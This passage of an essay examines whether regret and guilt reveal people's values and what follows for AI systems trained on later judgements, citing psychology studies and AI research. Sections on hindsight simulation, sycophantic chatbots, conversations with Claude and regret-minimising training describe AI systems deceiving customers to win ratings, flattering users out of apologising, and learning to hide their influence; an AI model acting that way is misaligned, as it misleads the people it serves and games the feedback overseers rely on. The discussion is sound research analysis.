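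For many of Maya's late nights, her judgements at different times agree, so nobody would have to choose between them. She might plan at 9 pm to stop at 11, still wish the next evening that she had, and feel the same in December. Her judgements about the night of the finale may differ. An assistant that recorded only her complaint at breakfast would count that night as a mistake, but one that also kept her later answers could show her that she had changed her mind by dinner.

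## Does guilt show a person's own values or other people's rules?

Suppose that months later, Daniel still feels guilty about the Saturdays when he broke his vow and took his daughter to the park, leaving work unfinished. He may feel guilty because his colleagues had to finish his share, and he cares about them. Or he may have grown up with a father who called anyone who rested on a Saturday lazy, and never asked himself whether he agrees. An assistant that learned from his guilt would learn something he endorses in the first case, but in the second it would be holding him to his father's rule.

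This problem is worse for guilt than for regret, because people can feel bound by a rule they don't accept. Priest also thinks the two emotions differ in focus. Someone who regrets not giving money to homeless people thinks mainly about the people who went without help, while someone who feels guilty thinks mainly about their own moral shortcoming. Guilt therefore depends heavily on the standard by which people judge themselves, which they may not have chosen.

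Guilt about breaking a rule can even make the rule look right. Andrade and Hoyle (2022) note that guilt and regret can dampen the pleasure of giving in to a temptation. Staying up for the series finale was worth it for Maya, since the pleasure was 12 and the downside was 10. If guilt about breaking her resolution takes away a third of the pleasure, the night is worth 8 − 10 = −2. She would then be right to think that she should have gone to bed, but only because of a resolution that she could drop.

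### Guilt and harm to other people

If people mostly feel guilty about harming those they care about, guilt should be fairly good evidence of their values. Two studies in *Guilt and regret* (Berndsen, Van der Pligt and colleagues, 2004) seemed to separate the two emotions. Guilt increased with the harm that people's behaviour did to others. Regret increased with the harm it did to themselves, but not with harm to others.

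Zeelenberg and Breugelmans doubted the second finding. The first of the two studies used a different story for each condition, so the stories differed in more than who got hurt. The second compared different kinds of harm, such as losing money oneself and disappointing somebody else. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans kept the harm the same and changed only the victim, as in their story about the broken foot. In another of their experiments, 64 students imagined leaving a bicycle unlocked outside a bakery and coming back five minutes later to find it gone. For half of them it was their own bicycle, and for the other half it was their mother's. They rated their reactions from 0 to 5:

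| Average rating | Own bicycle | Mother's bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.14 | 4.57 |
| Guilt | 3.68 | 4.57 |
| Thinking they had violated a moral norm | 1.21 | 3.25 |
| Wanting to apologise | 2.00 | 4.64 |
| Wanting forgiveness | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The difference in regret was too small to be reliable, but the others were not.

The researchers then asked 96 other students to describe a time when they had felt either regret or guilt. Of the 48 who described guilt, 42 had harmed someone else, compared with 30 of the 48 who described regret. The students also rated 20 thoughts, feelings and wishes they might have had at the time. Ratings for regret about harming others had a correlation of 0.92 with ratings for guilt, but only 0.20 with ratings for regret about harming oneself. An assistant would therefore learn more from who got hurt than from which word the person used. If Maya says she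 "regrets" snapping at her sister, she probably feels much the same as if she had called it guilt.

These results fit both the idea that guilt shows whom people care about and the idea that it shows other people's rules. Losing their mother's bicycle also made students more likely to think they had broken a moral rule. Nearly everyone learns as a child not to be careless with other people's things, so the students may have felt guilty because of their mother's loss, because of the rule, or both. To separate the two, an experiment would need some stories in which people cause harm without breaking any rule and others in which they break a rule without harming anyone. Six of the students' memories were close to the second kind, because the guilt was about something that mainly hurt the students themselves, such as breaking a diet or failing an exam after studying too little. Maya's guilt about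 her bedtime would be of this kind.

Even guilt about harming others depends on more than the harm. *Examining the role of relational utility in guilt and regret* describes a 2014 finding by Nelissen that people feel guiltier about hurting someone who is useful for their own future goals. Daniel might therefore feel guiltier about letting down the manager who decides on his promotion than about letting down his daughter, though he would readily say that his daughter matters more. An assistant that ranked his values by the strength of his guilt would wrongly put the manager above his daughter.

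*The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt* reports two studies with a total of 1,998 Chinese and American participants. People felt more regret about falling short of the person they would like to be than about falling short of the person they ought to be. The pattern for guilt was more complex than a simple reversal, so the results don't support a neat division in which regret reflects people's own hopes and guilt reflects what others demand of them.

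Guilt is also too common for an assistant to treat every instance as important. *The Functions of Guilt*, in Emotion Researcher, cites a study suggesting that people feel guilty for about 13% of their waking lives, or roughly two hours a day. Most of this guilt was mild, and people were most likely to feel it when thinking about themselves in relation to others.

### Guilt that a person disagrees with

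In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a man whose strict religious sect taught him that going to the theatre is wrong. He no longer believes this, but he says he still feels guilty when he goes. Philosophers call this a *recalcitrant emotion*, one that persists even though it conflicts with the person's own judgement. The usual example is fear of flying in someone who is sure that flying is safe. Huckleberry Finn's guilt about helping Jim wasn't recalcitrant, because he still believed the rules he had grown up with.

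Some philosophers hold that emotions are or contain judgements. If they are right, the theatregoer's guilt means he still judges that going to plays is wrong, even though he also judges that it isn't. An assistant would then have a reason to doubt that he has really given up the sect's morality. But this theory implies that anyone who fears flying while knowing it is safe has contradictory beliefs, which many critics find hard to accept.

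Others compare emotions to perceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you measure them with a ruler. In the same way, going to the theatre might still *seem* wrong to the man although he doesn't believe it is. If so, an assistant should usually trust his considered view, as it would trust the ruler. The philosopher Bennett Helm objected that nobody is irrational for seeing the illusion, whereas fearing what you believe is safe does seem irrational. The comparison also allows that the feeling may be right and the belief wrong, since people sometimes see things they had firmly believed weren't there.

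Rawls himself denied that the man feels guilt in the proper sense, because the man isn't about to apologise to anyone or resolve to see no more plays. He only has uneasy feelings that resemble guilt. Priest similarly uses "pseudo-regret" for the feeling of regret without the thought that normally goes with it, much as someone might feel a pang of jealousy after a blow to the head without being jealous of anybody.

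An assistant can use Rawls's observation without settling what emotions are, by asking what the person wants to do about the feeling. The students who imagined losing their mother's bicycle wanted to apologise, while the theatregoer would presumably rather keep going to plays and stop feeling bad about them. The test is imperfect, because people who have done something terrible may also only want the feeling to stop. But if Daniel wants to make it up to his colleagues, his guilt is better evidence of a value than if he only wants to enjoy his Saturdays without feeling guilty.

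Survivors of a disaster often feel guilty that they lived when others died, even when they know they did nothing wrong. Their guilt is mistaken as a judgment of what they did, but it may still show how much the people who died mattered to them. Priest's account of regret helps make sense of this, because she thinks people can reasonably regret events they played no part in, as long as they have a real connection to them. An assistant that inferred wrongdoing from a survivor's guilt would make a cruel mistake, but by ignoring the guilt it might miss something the survivor cares about deeply.

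Guilt can also be a symptom of illness. In *scrupulosity*, which clinicians usually treat as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, people persistently fear that they have sinned or behaved immorally. They may repeatedly confess the same small fault, or keep asking others for reassurance that they have harmed nobody. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, recalled in his autobiography that he kept confessing sins he had already confessed. His confessor told him to confess nothing more from his past unless it was very clear, but this didn't help because all of it seemed very clear to him.

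Someone with scrupulosity who constantly worries about having lied may value honesty and endorse it on reflection. But their guilt is weak evidence that they have lied, and no evidence that they would be better off thinking about honesty more. An assistant that responded to the guilt with reminders to be truthful would make things worse. Endless reassurance could also do harm. Therapists commonly help patients face their doubts without confessing or seeking reassurance, because the relief from doing either is brief and strengthens the habit.

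### Does guilt change what people do next?

If guilt about a lapse expresses something a person values, we would expect it to affect how they handle the next temptation. *How Guilt and Pride Shape Subsequent Self-Control* (Hofmann and Fisher, 2012) examined this with *experience sampling*, in which researchers repeatedly ask people during their ordinary days what they are doing and feeling. Furukawa repeated the work in Japan in 2025.

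In both studies, earlier guilt had some helpful links with self-control when a similar desire came up again. More guilt went with seeing the threatened goal as more important, feeling more conflict and resisting more, and these were in turn linked to not giving in. After accounting for these helpful links, Hofmann and Fisher also found that guilt about a lapse had a harmful effect. Furukawa didn't find this effect, so an online record of replications lists the result as mixed. The difference could be due to culture, other differences between the studies or chance. The helpful links are better supported because both studies found them.

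An observer who looked only at whether people gave in could miss these links. Suppose Maya tries to resist the next video on 40% of evenings, but on 60% if she felt guilty that morning. She gets to bed on time 70% of the time when she tries and 30% when she doesn't. Guilt then raises the share of nights she gets to bed on time from 46% to 54%. If it also discourages her enough to lower that share by eight percentage points, the share stays at 46%. Judging by a log of her bedtimes, guilt would seem to make no difference, although it made her try 50% more often. An assistant would learn more about whether she values sleep from her attempts than from her bedtimes.

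People also try to avoid guilt they expect to feel. Kotabe, Righetti and Hofmann (2019), in *How Anticipated Emotions Guide Self-Control Judgments*, studied how people weigh expected feelings when deciding whether to give in to temptation. Participants gave relatively high weight to expected guilt and relatively little to expected pride. They expected guilt to outlast the pleasure of giving in, although guilt about indulgence seems to fade over several years. Making guilt and pride more prominent led people to lean more towards self-control. An assistant that asked Maya every evening how guilty she would feel about staying up late might therefore get her to bed earlier, then wrongly treat the early nights as independent proof that her guilt had been right.

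Developers who collect only self-critical signals may miss useful evidence from pride. Bissing-Olson, Fielding and Iyer (2016) had 96 students record their environmentally friendly behaviour, and their pride and guilt about it, four times a day for three days. In periods when students did more for the environment, they felt more pride and less guilt. Pride was also followed by more such behaviour over the next two and a half hours, but only for some students.

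None of these changes in behaviour shows whose rule a person is following. The theatregoer might stop going to plays only because he is tired of feeling guilty, and his behaviour would then fit his guilt. An assistant could instead ask Daniel whether he would want his daughter to grow up to feel guilty about resting on a Saturday. If the thought appals him, he probably doesn't endorse the rule. This question won't work for every value, because people can hold themselves to standards they wouldn't wish on anyone else, such as those of a demanding vocation.

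### Which side is the real self?

Someone trying to help a person with an inner conflict may want to know which side is the person's "real" self. The philosopher Joshua Knobe discussed the case of Mark Pierpont, a Christian in the "ex-gay" movement who disapproved of his own attraction to men. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the public tends to think that Pierpont's desires reveal his real self, while most philosophers would look to his commitments and values. In a reply quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), the writer Noah Millman suspected that Pierpont would see his real self as "the one in conflict", because the desires and the repression both came from him.

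Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested how people decide such cases. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that it was wrong. Participants judged whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief as part of the true self but not the disapproving one, and conservatives did the opposite, so neither group consistently sided with reflection or with feeling.

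People's views about what someone values, and about who is weak-willed, show a similar pattern. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave each of 54 students one of two stories about Jim. In the first, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to a pull towards discrimination. In the second, loosely based on Huck, he believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to a pull towards equality. In both, he wishes he could stop feeling the pull, so he doesn't value what he is drawn to by Frankfurt's standard or by Watson's. Students were nevertheless more inclined to agree that he valued equality in the second story (an average of 4.41) than that he valued discrimination in the first (6.63), on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). They also thought that the pull towards equality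 came more from his true self. Their ratings of how far his feelings and his beliefs drew him hardly differed between the stories.

In another experiment in the same paper, with 139 adults, some read about a professional killer or robber who decides to quit but is swayed by the money and carries on. Others read about one who decides to carry on but is swayed by the feeling that it is wrong, and looks for honest work. Each man acts against his own decision. Participants rated how much they agreed that the man showed weakness of will on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.73 for the men who carried on and 2.74 for those who stopped. So a friend who calls Maya weak-willed may be expressing disapproval of late-night videos more than describing what went on in her mind.

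Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original true-self studies with 803 Americans, though not the one about the torn man. In one of them, participants read about people who had changed, for instance from promiscuous to monogamous or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. They rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from the person's true self:

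| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The pattern was much stronger than in the original study. The "liberal" changes included a greedy person becoming generous, which most conservatives would also welcome. The table may therefore understate how much people side with their own morals.

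These observers may not be mistaken. By "true self" they may partly mean the side of a person that ought to win, or they may assume that most people are good at heart, which is a reasonable guess about a stranger. But liberals and conservatives who read the same facts about a man reached opposite conclusions, so they can't all be right about him. That people are good deep down is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and each observer adds their own idea of what is good.

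Language models learn from what people write and from how people rate their answers, so they could easily pick up this habit. Developers can check by giving a model both versions of the torn man and seeing whether it always sides with his belief, always with his feelings, or with whichever side it approves of. They should also test everyday conflicts, because a model may handle sexuality and race more carefully than bedtimes. If raters reward healthy advice, the model may learn to treat the Maya who goes to bed at 11 and the Daniel in the park as the real ones.

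A fixed rule in favour of reflection would avoid this bias but would still suit some people better than others. *True to which self?* reports 11 studies (3,264 participants) on how satisfied people are with resisting or giving in to temptation. The more people relied on reason rather than feelings to make decisions, the more satisfied they were with having resisted.

When Maya says that the real her goes to bed at 11, she too may just be naming the side of herself she approves of. But the assistant is trying to learn what she approves of, not what an observer or the people who trained it approve of.

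## What happens when AI systems learn from later judgements

Developers could train a system on what Maya thinks at breakfast about having stayed up late watching videos, as well as on what she clicked at midnight. Whether this would serve her better depends partly on why her two judgements differ. She may have learned something in between, such as that the videos were dull, or she may have known everything relevant at midnight and given in to temptation. The answer also depends on whether the system can influence what she says at breakfast.

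### Rating advice after seeing the result

If people rate a shopping chatbot at the end of a chat, it can score well by raising their hopes, because they haven't yet received what they bought. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose *hindsight simulation*, which shows raters a likely result of the advice before they rate it. Exposing real people to bad results just to collect ratings would be difficult and often unethical, so a language model simulates both the customers and the results:

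1. The model plays a customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. The customer talks to the chatbots of two stores, which know the features of three televisions. The customer doesn't.
2. The customer buys one of the televisions or nothing.
3. The model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which store gave the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on thousands of these verdicts, so that it gives more answers like the ones that won.

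Without the third step, the customer judges each chatbot partly by the expectations it created, so a chatbot can win by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. The third step tends to make that chatbot lose, because nothing it said affects what the customer learns about the television.

The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In simulations with one small model, training on immediate verdicts produced a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a purchase score of −0.71. Training with simulated results lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the purchase score to 0.18.

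Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. They gave each person a requirement and let them question one of two chatbots with prepared answers. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

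| | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good. This is strong evidence that a system learns better from later judgements when the earlier ones rest on false information. Regret in this study meant finding out that a product lacked a required feature. The study isn't evidence about weakness of will, because the researchers assigned the requirements and kept them the same throughout, and nobody was tempted to act against their own judgement.

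Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight judgements get arbitrarily close to ideal ones if raters see far enough ahead. For example, if each step into the future counts 90% as much as the one before, raters who see 20 steps ahead miss at most about 11% of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. But the proof assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't cover advice that changes what they want.

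People can also be content in hindsight because they never learn what they missed. The researchers report a failure in which a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models were suitable, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated results mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The simulated result would confirm that the racks were adjustable, so the customer would have no reason for regret. Their remedy is to reveal more in the third step, including facts about the products the customer didn't buy. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to find those facts and tell the customer.

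### When the person already knows

More information wouldn't help Maya much at midnight, because she knows from experience how she will feel in the morning. An AI system needs a model of temptation to handle her case.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. In their model, every user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The thoughtful self decides whether to open an app. After that, if an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to leave.

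Suppose on an average evening Maya's thoughtful self wants five videos, each worth 1 more to her than whatever else she could be doing. Each further video leaves her worse off by 1. If no video appeals to her impulsive self, she watches five and gains 5. If five videos in six appeal to it, she watches another five on average after she has had enough, so she watches ten and gains nothing. If none appeal to it but the app finds better videos, so that her thoughtful self wants ten, she also watches ten but gains 10. Someone who saw only the length of her sessions couldn't tell the last two cases apart.

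The model also explains why people sometimes quit an app they use heavily. If the videos became any more tempting than in the second case, Maya would be better off never opening the app. Its developers would see her viewing time grow steadily and then drop to zero. Even developers who cared only about her welfare could cause this if they took longer viewing as a sign that she was better off.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build on this model and try to correct the problem with ratings. They assume that each item has a lasting value *u* and an immediate appeal *v* for each user, who picks the item with the highest choice score:

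choice score = λ × u + (1 − λ) × v

λ is the weight that the user gives to lasting value when choosing. Ratings depend on the same two qualities, but with a different weight. The researchers assume that this weight is always higher, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose a documentary has a lasting value of 8 and an appeal of 2 for Maya, and a prank video has a lasting value of 2 and an appeal of 9. When she chooses what to watch, suppose lasting value has a weight of one quarter and appeal three quarters. The documentary then scores 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 and the prank video scores 7.25, so she watches the prank video. If the weights are reversed when she rates the videos, the documentary scores 6.5 and the prank video 3.75. A system given the weights and both sets of scores could calculate the lasting value and appeal of each video.

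The result depends entirely on the assumption that ratings reflect lasting value better than clicks do. We can swap the value and appeal of each video, so that the documentary has a value of 2 and an appeal of 8, and swap the weights too, so that Maya cares more about lasting value when she chooses than when she rates. All four scores stay the same. In this version, she enjoys prank videos and gets a lot out of them, but rates documentaries highly because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them. No amount of data on her clicks and ratings could show which version is true. The assumption is therefore normative, like the ones that Armstrong and Mindermann say are unavoidable. It is plausible for many users, but less so for those who rate films by whether a strict parent would approve of them.

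Ratings may also come too early. If Maya rates a video at 1 am, she may be more reflective than when she chose it, but she hasn't yet had to get through the next morning tired.

Even if a system had the correct lasting value for every item, it couldn't just recommend the best ones, because people might not watch them. One of the researchers once ordered the four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned the DVD unwatched four months later, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore have the system account for what the person would do otherwise. Suppose it is midnight, and Maya will go to bed if she doesn't start a video. A night's sleep is worth 6 to her. If the system recommends a thriller worth 3 that she would start 90% of the time, the expected value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3. If it recommends a dry lecture worth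 2 that she would start 20% of the time, the expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2. The system should recommend the lecture, because Maya will probably skip it and go to bed, which is worth more to her than either video.

In the researchers' simulations, this method gave users more lasting value than four simpler ones. They also found evidence against relying on ratings alone, because a recommender that learned from clicks did better than one that learned from ratings when the alternatives to the app were tempting but worthless, such as online gambling. The click-based recommender did better because it kept people away from those alternatives.

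The researchers also tested the method on data from MovieLens, a website with 32 million film ratings, but the test is weaker evidence than the number of ratings suggests. The site had no record of which films people saw recommended and then chose, so the researchers simulated this, and no real person watched a film that the method recommended. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, estimated each film's appeal with their own model, and had the simulated users behave as the model predicts. The method did best in this test, which is to be expected because the simulation was built on the method's own assumptions.

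Some evidence comes from an experiment on Twitter (now X) users by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which Anwar and colleagues describe. Political tweets selected by users' stated preferences left them more satisfied and caused fewer negative emotions than those selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm. The algorithm also selected more antisocial content. This is a good reason for developers to ask people what they want. But people can state a preference before, during or after reading, so the experiment doesn't show that later judgements are better than earlier ones.

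### Teaching an algorithm by resisting it

Users can also try to train a recommender by refusing what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out mathematically how far ahead they would have to plan. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The person's thoughtful self decides whether to start a song, and their impulsive self decides how long to keep listening. They listen to the singer's songs for longer, so a platform that maximises listening time tends to play them.

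Skipping the singer's songs teaches the algorithm, but the listener gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to this person and the singer's songs 8. If other users' habits have already tilted the algorithm towards the singer, skipping is worthwhile only for someone who plans more than 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the singer's songs are worth 9, the threshold rises to 10 recommendations. People who plan less far ahead accept whatever the algorithm plays, so it never learns what they prefer.

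This is discouraging for people with present bias, who most need a better algorithm but are least able to train one. Shirali finds that a small nuisance can help, such as a disinterest button that takes an extra click and gives the user nothing in return. If the singer's songs hold the person's attention twice as long as calm music and the nuisance of the click is set at 1, the required number falls from 5 to 3.5. The button works because people can signal disinterest without giving up all of the tempting content. A brief report of regret in the morning might help in the same way.

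No human data supports the model, which assumes that users know how much each kind of content is worth to them. Maya isn't sure whether her late nights are a bad habit or her only free time, so she might not know when to press the button.

### Can a system change how guilty people feel?

So far, the system has had no influence on how people judge their choices afterwards. But people also talk to AI systems about things they feel bad about. If Daniel tells a chatbot that he left his colleagues to finish his work, it might reply that he did the right thing for his daughter. He may then feel better and never apologise.

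Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effects of such replies. They first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

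The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

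| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, with a live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

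Cheng and colleagues didn't measure guilt or regret directly. But wanting to apologise is closely linked to guilt, as in the experiment about the mother's stolen bicycle, so flattery probably reduced guilt too. The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because they had no neutral condition. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some participants may also have been right about their real conflicts, in which case the flattering chatbot was correct and the critical one made them feel worse than they should have.

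People rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. They trusted a reply less when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it changed their judgements about as much.

These experiments suggest that developers could fail to correct for flattery if they replaced immediate ratings with a later count of regrets, because flattery may improve both scores. They would fail less often if the effect wore off, for instance when Daniel noticed that his colleagues had stopped inviting him to lunch. The researchers measured people's judgements only right after the advice, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts.

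### Regret in conversations with Claude

Some people come to regret what an AI system led them to do, and tell it so. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation leads people to believe something false, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They used Claude to classify the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

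Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm, such as when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person. To identify actual harm, they looked for signs such as regret. Under their rule for moral judgements, a conversation counts as actual harm only if the user adopted a view from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. A user meets the rule by saying that the AI convinced them something was acceptable and that they now realise they don't believe it. Saying only "I regret doing it" isn't enough, nor is regretting an act just because it turned out badly. If the evidence is unclear, the classifier outputs "unknown".

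This rule avoids two of the problems with regret described earlier. It excludes regret that is only about bad luck, and it requires people to say that the view was never really theirs. But it is so strict that the researchers found no cases in the 1.5 million conversations. A case would count only if a person took on a moral view, came to reject it and blamed the AI, all within one conversation.

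The researchers found people who had acted against their values in about 0.018% of conversations (roughly 270). Typically, someone had sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude wrote or helped to write, and regretted it at once. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such regret is unusually informative because the person identifies both the act and the influence behind it.

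False beliefs were more common, at about 0.048% of conversations. For these, the classifier also accepted other evidence, such as a user saying that the conversation had convinced them of something false. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and ended relationships or sent hostile messages because of them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. A system that looked only for regret would therefore have missed most of these cases, where the AI's influence was strongest.

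Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values got a much lower share. This doesn't prove that users notice this kind of harm, because the researchers had identified many of these cases by the users' regret, and people who have just told an AI that they regret listening to it are unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

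The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage this kind of influence. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. So the reward model neither favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor discouraged them.

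All of these rates are rough. The classifier made mistakes, though its ratings were usually within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and missed anyone who felt regret a week later or told only a friend, so they regard their figures for actual harm as lower bounds. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and users of other assistants may differ from users of Claude.

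### Why low regret is a poor training target

An assistant can reduce regret without helping anyone, as Armstrong warned when he described a "regret-minimiser". This is a risk of training systems to cause as little regret as possible, which seems a natural step if regret often shows that something went wrong.

Suppose Maya stays up late on 100 nights and, on reflection, wouldn't stand by 40 of them. As in an earlier example, she voices regret after 60% of those 40 nights and 20% of the other 60, which makes 24 + 12 = 36 regrets. One assistant helps her get to bed on time on 20 of the 40 nights she wouldn't stand by, and her regrets fall to 12 + 12 = 24. Another does nothing at night but tells her every morning that she deserved some time to herself, and she then voices regret after only 20 of the 100 nights. Training to reduce voiced regret would favour the second assistant, although Maya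 still stays up late on all 40 nights she wouldn't stand by.

Some assistants would score worse for being honest. If a chatbot told the dishwasher customer after the sale that there had been a suitable model for $180 less, the customer would feel regret that they would not have felt otherwise. Daniel might also feel regret if an assistant told him how his absence had affected his colleagues. In both cases the regret would be accurate, and it would be useful because the customer could return the dishwasher and Daniel could apologise.

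If developers responded by forbidding the assistant to talk people out of their regrets, it couldn't help the man who feels guilty about going to the theatre because of a sect he has left, or a survivor who blames herself for a disaster. Both might be better off if someone helped them see that they had done nothing wrong. To tell this kind of help from flattery, the developers would need to know whether the guilt was justified, which they can't learn from a count of regrets.

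Sharma and colleagues count only regret that people blame on the AI. This works better for finding harm than it would for training. An assistant trained to avoid this blame could learn to give better advice, but it could also learn to make its influence harder to notice. It might use a series of questions to lead Daniel to the conclusion it favours, so that he would later blame only himself. It could also change what people want until they approve of the result, as in the formal models of changing preferences.

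Hindsight simulation avoids some of these problems because the chatbot has no control over whether the television has 8K resolution, and the customer set that requirement before the conversation began. The customer still remembers the chat when giving a verdict, so a charming chatbot might win some forgiveness for a bad purchase, but it can't hide that the purchase was bad. Developers lack this protection when they train an assistant on Maya's regret. Her complaint at breakfast is about how much her evening was worth compared with her sleep, and the assistant may have spent weeks discussing that with her.

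## How an assistant could use these signals without paternalism

Even if an assistant knew for certain that Maya would rather be asleep at midnight, that alone wouldn't entitle it to stop the videos. Her flatmate may know the same thing and still have no right to take her phone away.

### Better off by whose judgement?

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to reconcile steering people with respecting their values. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any, for instance by putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

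In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), Sugden objects that this phrase has two meanings, one of which is what people would choose with full information and perfect self-control. He imagines Bill, who eats fatty food for years, thinks his diet is sensible, and has a heart attack. An expert might say that a better-informed Bill would have eaten differently, but Bill himself made no such judgement before he fell ill, so anyone who had nudged him towards salad would have been relying on the expert's judgement.

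The phrase can also refer to a judgement that people actually hold and act against. At a dinner party, Thaler noticed that his guests were filling up on cashew nuts, so he moved the bowl to the kitchen. The guests could have gone there for more, but they thanked him. Sugden agrees that they wanted this nudge, but he thinks such cases are much rarer than Thaler and Sunstein suppose.

To show why, Sugden imagines asking Jane why she usually chooses cream cake over fruit when she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she always resolves to have fruit but can't resist the cake, or she might say that she will eat better when she is older, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Sugden guesses that answers like the last two would be more common, because most people prefer not to explain their behaviour as a mistake. Jane might even say, "I don't believe in being obsessive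 about my resolutions." If she says this in a calm moment, nobody can claim that eating the cake goes against her own judgement.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that many people do admit to weakness. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% agreed, though most of those agreed only "somewhat". Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, answers that the question covered any issue, however small, in any part of life. It also began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves, such as a button that locks online gamblers out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or one for every 900 users. But this figure doesn't settle how common self-control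 problems are either, because many of those users may rarely bet, and the gym experiment showed that use of such tools is a poor guide to who needs them.

Sugden and Sunstein also disagree about what to do when a person's judgements conflict. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is equally content either way. Sunstein accepts that the doctor can't use Thomas's own judgement to decide which to stress. He suggests looking directly at Thomas's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. He still thinks people's own judgement is a useful standard because it rules some nudges out. For example, moving the salads to the front of a cafeteria would fail the standard if a customer chose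 one but disliked it.

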